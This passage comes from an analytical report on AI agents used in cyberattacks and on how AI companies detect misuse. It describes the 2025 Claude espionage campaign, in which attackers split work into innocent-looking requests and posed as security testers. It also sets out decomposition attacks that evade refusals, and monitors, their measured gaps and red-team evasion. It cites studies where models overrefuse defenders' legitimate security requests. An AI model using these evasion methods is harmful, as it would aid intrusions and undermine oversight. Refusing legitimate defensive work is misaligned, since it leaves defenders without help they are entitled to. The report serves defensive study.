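A search for someone's identity ends once the searcher finds a matching record. In most of the deanonymisation tests, the researchers could confirm a match with almost no effort because they already had the correct answers. A real searcher would not have them, but could often check a suggested name against the person's posts in a few minutes.

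The effect on the cost formula is large. The example below applies the Hacker News success rates to 1,000 profiles at $2.50 each and uses the assumed token price for the enzyme search. The checking costs are invented, and so is the assumption that two of the 19 enzyme reports lead to something useful.

| | Identifying people | Finding useful enzyme systems |
|---|---|---|
| Search | $2,500 | $4,300 |
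| Candidates to check | 744 | 19 |
| Cost of checking one | $5 | $50,000 |
| Useful results | 670 | 2 |
| Cost per useful result | about $9 | about $477,000 |
| The same with free computing | about $6 | $475,000 |

Free computing would cut the cost of identifying a person by 40%, but the cost of a useful enzyme system by less than 1%. Cheaper agents therefore make it much easier to identify people in bulk, but biologists still have to pay for nearly all of the laboratory work.

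Agents could save biologists more by helping them choose what to test. If the agents ranked both useful candidates among the first five of the 19, the laboratory could stop after five tests, and each useful result would cost about $127,000. That saving would justify a much larger computing budget than the enzyme search had. In a separate project to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, Anthropic gave its models up to 12,500 hours of processing on Nvidia H100 chips over a 48-hour session, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. The models generated designs with existing software and then screened them.

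## What attackers caught using Claude did

Attackers don't publish their costs or failure rates, so outsiders learn how criminals and spies use agents mainly from the companies that catch them. In November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic published long accounts of people who used Claude to break into computer systems. In both, agents did work that used to take a team of skilled intruders. Neither account describes a criminal assigning one agent to each file of a program, as defenders had been doing since at least early 2026.

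### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack other organisations, and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

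The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. This was a decomposition attack, because the answers were useful mainly when combined. It was also a limited form of parallel search. Agents examined several targets at once and catalogued hundreds of services on them, but people had already chosen the targets. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity.

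Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In a shorter summary, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and using a flaw, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. If the operator's shorter times went with Claude's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, people contributed about 3 to 5% of the hours in these examples. That is well below the 10 to 20% Anthropic gives for human effort overall. Choosing targets and setting up the software may account for the difference, but Anthropic doesn't define what its percentages measure.

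Claude also made many mistakes. It overstated its findings, reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to validate every result. Some results would have been easier to check than others. Software can test a password almost instantly, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is public may require someone who knows the subject. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

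### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's 2025 report gave none of the traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that attack reports usually list to help other defenders look for the same intruder. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who complained that little of the report was verifiable and that it did not identify the tools used or the information taken. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one from October 2025 by the security company Volexity, which included such traces for another group that Volexity believed was using language models.

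Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta, which had released open-weight models, also had an interest in the argument. Neither company's motives settle whether Anthropic's account is accurate. The missing traces are a more serious problem, because only Anthropic could read the attackers' conversations with Claude.

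Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* mostly accepted that something like the campaign had happened, but doubted how much Claude had done alone. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found the model's errors and low success rate believable, but thought parts of the story were probably overstated. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen saw a model coordinating work under human direction, and thought existing software and scripts could have been about as efficient. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks trivial but the coordination new. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that Anthropic and outside experts agreed that effective attacks still required skilled people.

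Whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work could make a large difference to the number of victims, although Live Science concludes that the importance of the case doesn't depend on it. If skilled labour is the bottleneck and a model does half of it, the same team can attack twice as many targets. At 80% the team can attack five times as many, and at 90% ten times as many. These multiples assume that people would otherwise have done the work Claude did. If that work included pursuing false leads that Claude had created, the real gain was smaller.

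### A search of 1.8 million apps

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, addresses some of these complaints. For several groups, it lists traces that other defenders can look for. Microsoft had published an account of one group's methods in July. Outsiders still can't check what Claude did in each operation.

A French-speaking operator ran the clearest exhaustive search in the report. Anthropic suspects the operator belongs to the circle around ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. The operator used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. This search and a second collection of stolen keys supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed break-ins linked to the operator.

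A conventional scanner searched the apps, and Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude was involved in that stage. A criminal had little reason to use agents for it. Many access keys have a recognisable format, and software can check a key by trying it, so searching and checking cost very little per app. Giving each app its own agent would cost $3.6 million at the $2 per agent assumed in the first section's example. Running a scanner on ten machines for a month would cost $7,200, assuming $1 an hour per machine. Agents might find credentials that a scanner misses, as the models did in the Enron e-mails, but someone who already has more keys than they can use gains little from a more thorough search.

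Claude helped intruders after a key had let them into a system they had never seen. Agents worked out how the system was arranged, wrote and ran scripts, and copied data. Operators often gave them only a general goal, and might not have understood the system themselves. In one case, an intruder went from a single stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took log-in tokens belonging to more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work.

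Suppose a scan produces 500 working keys, and a skilled intruder needs two days to exploit each one. One person would need about four years to get through them all, and many of the keys would stop working in that time. Ten agents, each taking three hours per key, would finish in a little over six days. The scanner already made keys easy to find, but without agents most of them would have gone unused. The example leaves out the time people spend choosing victims and negotiating payment.

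Anthropic concludes that AI has reduced attackers' costs while leaving the possible payoffs largely unchanged, which makes previously marginal targets worth attacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues predicted this in 2025. One attacker claimed to have also collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted, so a company that pays for a bug report can't assume the sender is honest.

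Some attackers stole AI access keys from victims and ran their own operations on those accounts. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks, and a politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. An attacker with a stolen key can run agents for free until the owner notices or the provider cuts off access.

### Speed, breadth and new exploits

Anthropic acknowledges the danger of models developing exploits on a large scale, but sees a greater risk in attackers working faster and more widely at every stage of an operation, with fewer resources. One politically motivated hacker targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14. Another operator, who wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, found a method that worked against an AI company and tried it, with small changes, on about 30 such companies in four days. The operator never got access to the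 model.

According to Anthropic, none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. Operations that gave Claude more autonomy were not always more harmful, and people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. People generally kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

Anthropic's judgement fits these cases, but it may reflect which models the attackers used. Apart from one case of illicit model copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos-class models or of Fable, its strongest generally available model. In the tests on Firefox and Windows, Mythos Preview was far better than publicly available models at building exploits. Attackers limited to weaker models would therefore probably gain more from speed than from new exploits. The larger risk may change if criminals get a model as capable as Mythos Preview without effective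 safeguards.

Anthropic may have found so little misuse of these models because access was restricted and safeguards were stronger, but it may also have failed to detect some misuse. Fable 5 also launched partway through the period, so attackers had less time to try it.

Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that was already using weaker models to look for unknown flaws. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and its members included two computing undergraduates. Its agents searched security products and network equipment for vulnerabilities, even while the operators were away. Several agents worked in parallel, went through the software component by component and had instructions to support their claims with evidence. The group then tested possible exploits on its own copies of the products. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

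This is the closest case in the report to the defenders' one-agent-per-file searches. Anthropic doesn't say how many components the agents examined, whether each component had its own agent, or what the search cost. It describes the dozen or so finds only as possible zero-days, although the group had confirmed several previously unknown flaws in another product. Spies can afford searches that would lose money for a criminal, so Florêncio and Herley's argument that attacks must be profitable on average doesn't apply to them. This case is therefore weak evidence that such a search would be profitable for a criminal gang.

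### An attacker's framework on an open server

Google's evidence of attackers using agents did not come from watching a single company's customers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google found one such system on an attacker's exposed server, along with data taken from victims.

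The system monitored popular web applications for security patches. It compared the code before and after each patch to identify the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it, all without human approval. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind against real targets. The attacker seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

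Google believes attackers may find patched flaws more efficient to exploit than zero-days, because a patch gives the model a limited amount of material to examine. An exploit built from a patch works only on systems whose owners have not installed the patch, but that can still leave many possible victims. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a print-management product, as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked an attack campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and probably also relied on language models.

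John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, reached much the same conclusion as Anthropic. Quoted in Mancini's *Google* (2026), an article for The Hill, he said that the attacks exploited unfixed problems with greater speed and scale but did not use groundbreaking methods. Of Google's stages of the threat, the one reached so far still involves at least one human operator. So the absence of a "human in the loop" describes how the system turned patches into attacks, while somebody still had to set it up and decide what to do with the stolen data.

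Six months earlier, Google had found a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. This was the company's first such case, according to its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The group had planned to use the exploit widely against a popular open-source administration tool, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but mistakes in its code probably interfered with the plan. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, which issued a patch.

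Google had high confidence that a model had helped find the flaw and build the exploit. It cited signs in the exploit's code, including a severity score that a model had apparently invented. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that one found the flaw. A person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Even if a model found it, one conversation about one suspicious file could have been enough. The case shows that criminals had an AI-built zero-day exploit by May 2026, but not that they had searched a whole program with many agents.

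### What caught misuse can and cannot reveal

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and novel, so they don't show how common any kind of attack is. It also tries to judge how much harm AI added, but it could observe only what attackers did with AI. In the credential scan, for example, the operator could have run the scanner without Claude and might still have broken into some of the same companies, only more slowly.

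Careless attackers are probably also overrepresented. The operator who scanned the apps exposed the address of one of the rented machines, and Google found the patch-based system because its owner had left a server open. That system could use several companies' models and local ones, so no single AI company could have seen all of its activity. A criminal who downloaded an open-source program and searched it with an open-weight model would leave no record with any AI company, and would not touch a victim's network until they used what the search had found.

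Anthropic would probably have wanted to publish a search run by criminals because it prefers novel cases, so the absence of one is slightly more informative. Suppose Anthropic detects one such search in five and publishes every one it detects. If criminals had run ten on Claude, the chance that all ten escaped notice would be only about 11%. With three, it would be about 51%. The lack of a published case is therefore evidence against a large number of these searches on Claude, but hardly any evidence against a few, and it tells us nothing about searches on other models.

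Criminals may also have had little need for exhaustive searches, because stolen credentials and published patches gave them cheaper ways in than a search like Anthropic's of OpenBSD. Stolen AI keys weaken this explanation, since an attacker who doesn't pay for computing can afford a wasteful search. The attacker would still have to sort through the false alarms.

Other kinds of evidence can fill some of the gaps. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on Google's work for organisations that attackers had broken into, which can reveal attacks that no AI company noticed. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses statistics on disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities, and concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Researchers can detect that change without catching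 any of the people responsible, but the statistics count an exploited flaw the same way whether a thousand agents or one intruder found it.

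## Safeguards that judge one request at a time

Many of the safeguards AI companies use to prevent misuse judge each request by itself. Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that resemble harmful examples. An input filter is a separate classifier that blocks requests that look harmful. Both can work well when a request states a harmful goal. But if someone spreads the goal over several requests in separate conversations, no single request contains it. This is why each job the operators gave Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign looked legitimate. A stricter filter would catch more of these requests, but it would also block honest people who ask similar things.

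The idea of a decomposition attack on a language model comes from two papers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that a strong model can contribute to misuse without giving a harmful answer, if someone combines its work with that of a weaker, unguarded model. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, showed that harmless-looking answers can together reveal forbidden information, and proved that a safeguard can guarantee a limit on such leaks only by making the model less useful.

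### How much a guarded model adds

A harmful answer from a guarded model matters less if the attacker could have got it elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, therefore measure misuse uplift, which is how much more of a harmful task someone completes with a guarded strong model than with an unguarded weak one:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

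Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share of them an attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone.

Most existing tests could not measure this, because either weak models could already do the tasks or strong models did them without refusing. Brown and colleagues generated thousands of new questions and kept about 1% of them, leaving 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. They had no expert answer key, so they kept only questions that several strong models answered the same way.

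In the version of the study revised in April 2026, GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. When the researchers split each question into several requests, the figure rose to 45–51%, depending on the version of the attack. The uplift is smaller than this increase suggests, because the weak model did about as well as guessing. If each question had four options, guessing would give 25%, and the uplift would be 20 to 26 percentage points. Picking the right option is also much easier than doing something dangerous with it.

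The gain came from avoiding refusals. GPT-5 answered about 48% of the partial requests, compared with about 1% of the original questions. Dividing questions that a model would have answered directly lowered its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, and dividing them raised this only to 79–82%. The gain was smaller on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly.

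Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested agents that could act as well as answer. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, messaging and file storage. Six of the seven agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused most tasks when they received them whole, but seldom refused the pieces:

| Six of the seven agents | Whole task | Divided task |
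|---|---|---|
| Refused | 88 to 96% | 5.5 to 17% |
| Completed in full | at most 2.8% | 43 to 68% |

The seventh agent, which ran a small open-weight model, refused only 24% of the whole tasks. When the agents failed to complete a divided task, it was usually because they made a mistake carrying it out. As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a weak model with its safety training removed. It completed none of them even though it never refused, so removing a weak model's refusals would not have been enough to get the whole tasks done.

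Three filters that were not used to build the benchmark labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless. Tasks had six pieces on average. If a filter had a 3% chance of flagging each piece, independently of the others, it would flag at least one piece in about 17% of six-piece tasks. With a 10% chance, it would do so in nearly half of them. But the pieces look like ordinary work, so a filter that strict might also block about a tenth of similar requests from honest users.

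Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation after every piece, so their results show how a safeguard performs without a record of earlier pieces. They did not test whether a monitor with the full history would have done better.

### Adding the user's history

A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. Researchers often compare monitors by their AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, as the monitor becomes stricter. The area under it equals the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

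Brown and colleagues first tested Llama Guard 3, a standard filter from Meta, on single requests. Its AUC was 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, but only 0.60 on divided requests. Training the filter on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76. The harmless requests also came from biology questions, which makes this a fair test of dual-use work, but a filter might separate harmful requests from everyday traffic more easily.

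The researchers then built a monitor that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests and gives them to a language model to judge together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the extra history helped much more when the judge was better at connecting the requests. A user trying to avoid detection could still raise the false-positive rate of every version. The monitor also works only if the company can tell that the requests come from the same user.

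*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reports the most optimistic result. It introduces DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering systems, each with a version divided into harmless-looking parts. The divided versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. A sequential monitor, which judges each new request together with everything before it, stopped up to 93% of the attacks. The monitor used a small, cheap model with a carefully written prompt, and outperformed Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The researchers call this kind of defence "surprisingly easy" and report that it also held up against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

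This is consistent with the weaker results of Brown and colleagues, because their monitor had to pick the parts of a task out of a history of up to 400 requests, while the sequential monitor had them all in one conversation. Recognising a harmful goal is apparently much easier than finding the requests that belong to it.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting harmful tasks split into requests across separate sessions. For each new request, the system searches a store of past requests for ones that may serve the same purpose, even if the subject or wording is different, and then asks a language model to judge them together. With one judge, Qwen3-8B, retrieving five earlier requests instead of one raised the share of harmful requests it recognised from 52% to 74%. About 91% of its flags were correct, but that share would be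 much lower in ordinary use, where harmful requests are rarer than in the test.

The search worked less well when the store contained many similar requests with other purposes. Liao and colleagues placed the test requests among 50,000 real ones from chatbot users and added some similar requests meant to confuse the search. The five search methods they compared then ranked a true match first for 88 to 96% of requests from harmless tasks, but for only 51 to 62% of those from harmful tasks. The researchers warn that such a system may combine unrelated requests into an apparent plot and block an innocent user. It would also have to keep and search people's private conversations. They present it as a way to choose cases for review, not as a complete defence.

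Liao and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 refused fewer than 2% of the partial questions outright and partly refused another 19%. They argue that even a partial refusal can contain enough useful information to contribute to a harmful whole.

### Flags at the wrong time

A monitor can recognise a harmful conversation but flag it too late to prevent the harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests the timing of flags on about 6,200 transcripts built at Oxford. The transcripts cover decomposition attacks and prompt injection, in which an agent follows a malicious instruction hidden in something it reads, such as an e-mail.

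The researchers mark a harm window in each harmful transcript. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the final goal. If the window runs from message 20 to message 30, a first flag at message 25 counts as a success. A first flag at message 12 is too early, because the agent has not yet done or agreed to anything harmful, and one at message 35 is too late. In the decomposition transcripts, the typical window was 10 messages long.

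The table shows how four monitors, all running Google's Gemma 4 model, performed on decomposition attacks. The last two columns apply to a company that accepts a false-positive rate of up to 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
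| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious extracts from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Monitors that focused on the agent's actions did better. They also detected prompt injection, where the monitor that evaluated the conversation's purpose was little better than guessing.

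Scoring an early flag as a complete failure is severe, because a company that stops an attack ten messages too soon has still stopped it, and the limit on false positives already restricts how many harmless conversations the monitor may interrupt. But early flags do suggest that a monitor is acting on suspicion before the agent has done anything wrong. In another test, Pramod and colleagues changed transcripts so that the agent refused at the point where it would first have committed to harm. Monitors that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations with most of the models tested. They were apparently responding partly to how dangerous the conversation sounded.

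The exact percentages are uncertain. One model wrote all the agents' replies, and language models decided where the windows opened. Two of these models labelled the same 40 transcripts and chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. Allowing flags up to four messages early raised the scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. The thresholds were chosen on the test data, and fixing them beforehand lowered the scores by about 12 points on average.

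Even with perfect timing, a false-positive rate of 10% would make a monitor's flags hard to act on. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 94% of them will flag 94 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones in every 100,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A company could check the flagged conversations more closely, but it could hardly block every flagged user.

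### How far this applies to parallel search

Studies of decomposition attacks, by design, use tasks that differ from a parallel search. For example, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) includes a task only if the guarded service refuses it when asked directly and no single request is enough to complete it. In a search for vulnerabilities, by contrast, an agent given the right file can succeed alone, and the service may do the work for anyone who asks.

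In July 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Fable 5's filters sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, which are prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Searching for vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find counts as low-risk dual-use. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, though it still blocks a large fraction of the low-risk category as a safety margin. It aims to block exploit development and searches for flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. For high-risk work, Anthropic writes, the difference between legitimate and harmful use depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

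Anthropic's distinction between the two kinds of vulnerability search applies the concept of misuse uplift, but an input filter can hardly enforce it when a search assigns one agent to each file. The request is the same whether the file contains a difficult flaw, an easy one or none. A filter on the model's answers has more information because it can assess a reported flaw, but it still has to estimate whether other models would have found that flaw.

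The uplift formula can also understate what a strong model adds to a search. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which a guarded strong model finds 20 and an unguarded weak one finds 12. The formula gives an uplift of eight percentage points. But different models often find different flaws. If both models found only seven of the same flaws, an attacker who already had the weak model would gain 13 new flaws from the strong one. The attacker would not need to divide or disguise any requests, because the strong model would accept each one as ordinary security work.

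Reading all of a user's requests together helps less here than it does with a decomposition attack, because a thousand requests to check a thousand files still look like a defender's audit. The monitor that keeps the 30 most suspicious requests would have little basis for choosing among them. A later request for an exploit, or an attempt to use a flaw against someone else's system, would be much better evidence of misuse, but an attacker may do that work elsewhere.

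The harm window also has no obvious place in such a transcript. An agent that reads a file and accurately reports a flaw has done what a defender wants. Harm begins when somebody uses the report to attack, possibly weeks later and outside the service. A flag during the search would be early by the Oxford definition, even if the user was malicious, and after the search there may be no messages left to flag.

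Stricter filters would also hurt defenders, whom the current ones already obstruct. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers, and found that models refused legitimate requests because defenders and attackers use the same terms. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey that summarises the results, reports that models refused the defensive requests 2.72 times as often as neutral ones, including 43.8% of those about making systems more secure. The survey also warns that asking users their purpose does not solve the problem, because a claim of authorisation can help a reviewer but does not prove who is asking.

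Refusals can also be worse for a defender than for an attacker. Suppose a filter randomly blocks half of all requests about the hypothetical program with 25 flaws from the first section. An attacker would still find about 12 flaws and may need only one. A defender using the same service would also find about 12, leaving about 13 unrepaired. To keep the attacker from finding any, the filter would have to block nearly every request, including those from defenders, unless the company could exempt defenders whose identity it had checked.

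Safeguards on single requests are more useful after the search, when the attacker needs an exploit. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark for deciding whether models are safe to release, therefore scores requests for security analysis, demonstrations of a flaw and exploits separately. It measures how much work a model's answer would save an attacker and also counts unnecessary refusals as failures. Building an exploit usually takes several dependent steps in one conversation, and sequential monitors have done best in that setting. Blocking exploit building also withholds more from an attacker than blocking the search would, because Mythos Preview's lead over public models was wider in building exploits than in recognising flaws.

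## Detecting misuse across many accounts

When someone spreads a task over many accounts, a monitor that reads one account at a time will find little evidence of misuse. The company running the model can look across accounts because all their requests pass through its servers. Cluster-level monitoring groups similar or connected activity from different accounts and judges each group. Anthropic was already catching spammers this way in 2024, and by 2026 researchers had built versions fast enough to block a request before the model answered it.

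### Sorting conversations by subject

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations. A model first reads each conversation and writes a short description of what the user wanted. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, and descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. A standard clustering method then groups similar lists. For each group, a model reads a sample of the descriptions and writes a title and a summary. Clio then arranges thousands of groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with a broad heading such as writing and work down to a narrow group such as formulaic text for search engines.

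Clio has four privacy measures. A model leaves out private details when it describes a conversation, and again when it summarises a group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final summaries. On about 19,500 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

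One run of Clio produced a large group of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that somebody was coordinating them to produce spam, and removed them. Clio groups requests by meaning, so it can connect accounts that word the same request differently, which a search for identical text would miss.

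For this kind of work, Anthropic switches off two privacy measures, the minimum group size and the final audit, and allows a small number of authorised staff to trace a group back to individual accounts.

Clio reports patterns, so it is of little use for finding a single dangerous conversation. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove the absence of misuse or establish what a user intends. A search with one agent per file would probably form a conspicuous group, because thousands of conversations would have almost the same description. But the group's title would not show whether the searcher was an attacker or a defender.

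### Summaries of summaries

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) described a second Anthropic system. The company had recently released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. If a user asks it to click a button on a website, that one click doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

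Hierarchical summarisation condenses each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single request, so a model can summarise them again as a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and cites the exchanges that support its conclusions. Anthropic usually produces one report per user, so the method examines individuals more closely than Clio, which compares many users in little detail.

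Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not listed that danger. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst misuse it had found by then was a small amount of advertising spam.

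A report of this kind would make it obvious if one account searched a thousand files for vulnerabilities. But if ten accounts split the files between them, Anthropic would have ten less striking reports and would still need a tool like Clio to connect them.

### Judging groups as requests arrive

Both Anthropic systems mainly help staff investigate what has already happened. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to interrupt an attack in progress. Davis Brown also led the 2025 study of misuse uplift, but with a different team and monitor. The test attack divided hacking-competition exercises among agents in separate accounts, so that no single transcript revealed the purpose. An ordinary monitor, which reads each transcript separately, caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent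 attacks.

The new monitor clusters agents' contexts, meaning the latest request together with the conversation so far. A cheap language model first gives each context a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The system then embeds the context and compares it with the centre of every existing cluster. If no centre is close enough, the context starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one and shifts that cluster's centre slightly. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious contexts, whichever accounts they came from. Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier transcript. If 100,000 transcripts fall into 1,000 clusters, each new request needs 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000.

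A language model reads several contexts together only if the new request's suspicion score is high, though not high enough for outright refusal, or if the request's cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions. Evidence is sufficient when the highest suspicion scores in the cluster add up to a large enough total and a certain number of earlier contexts exceed a minimum score. The model then allows or refuses the new request.

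Suppose the system triggers a review when the five highest scores are each at least 0.4 and add up to more than 2.5. Five contexts that score 0.55 each add up to 2.75, so they trigger one, even though a monitor that refuses only at 0.8 would have allowed every one of them. A thousand contexts that score 0.1 each don't trigger a review, because the top five add up to only 0.5. Because only the highest scores count, a popular harmless task doesn't set off the rule, but the rule would probably also miss a large search in which each request looks like ordinary security work.

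The researchers hid 50 attacks among records of coding and web agents, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request. Both monitors in the table used GPT-4.1 mini.

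| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1 to 87.2% | 2.35 to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows show the benefit most clearly. To catch 85% of the campaigns in a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations, the ordinary monitor would interrupt about 2,450 of the harmless conversations and the clustering monitor about 1,170. The clustering monitor was also quicker, needing about 25 harmful steps for the campaigns that took longest to detect, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor set to catch 68%. The researchers counted a missed campaign at its full length, so part of that difference comes from the clustering monitor catching more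 campaigns.

The clustering monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. The rest took longer, mostly because a model also had to read the related contexts.

These results assume that the parts of an attack resemble each other enough to land in the same or neighbouring clusters, and that harmful conversations are fairly common. The monitor's advantage had already narrowed when harmless traffic grew from 10 to 100 times the harmful traffic, and a large AI company would expect harmful conversations to be far rarer than one in 101. The monitor's instructions treated all the hacking-competition tasks as forbidden, and Brown and colleagues warn that such a policy can block legitimate defensive work. The harmless traffic came from general coding and web tasks, so the false-positive rates are weak evidence of how often the monitor would interrupt a security company's audit.

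Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names and exposed two weaknesses. Related activity could split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, and ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to check several related clusters and rank the evidence. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same prompt in different accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

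### Matching requests without accounts

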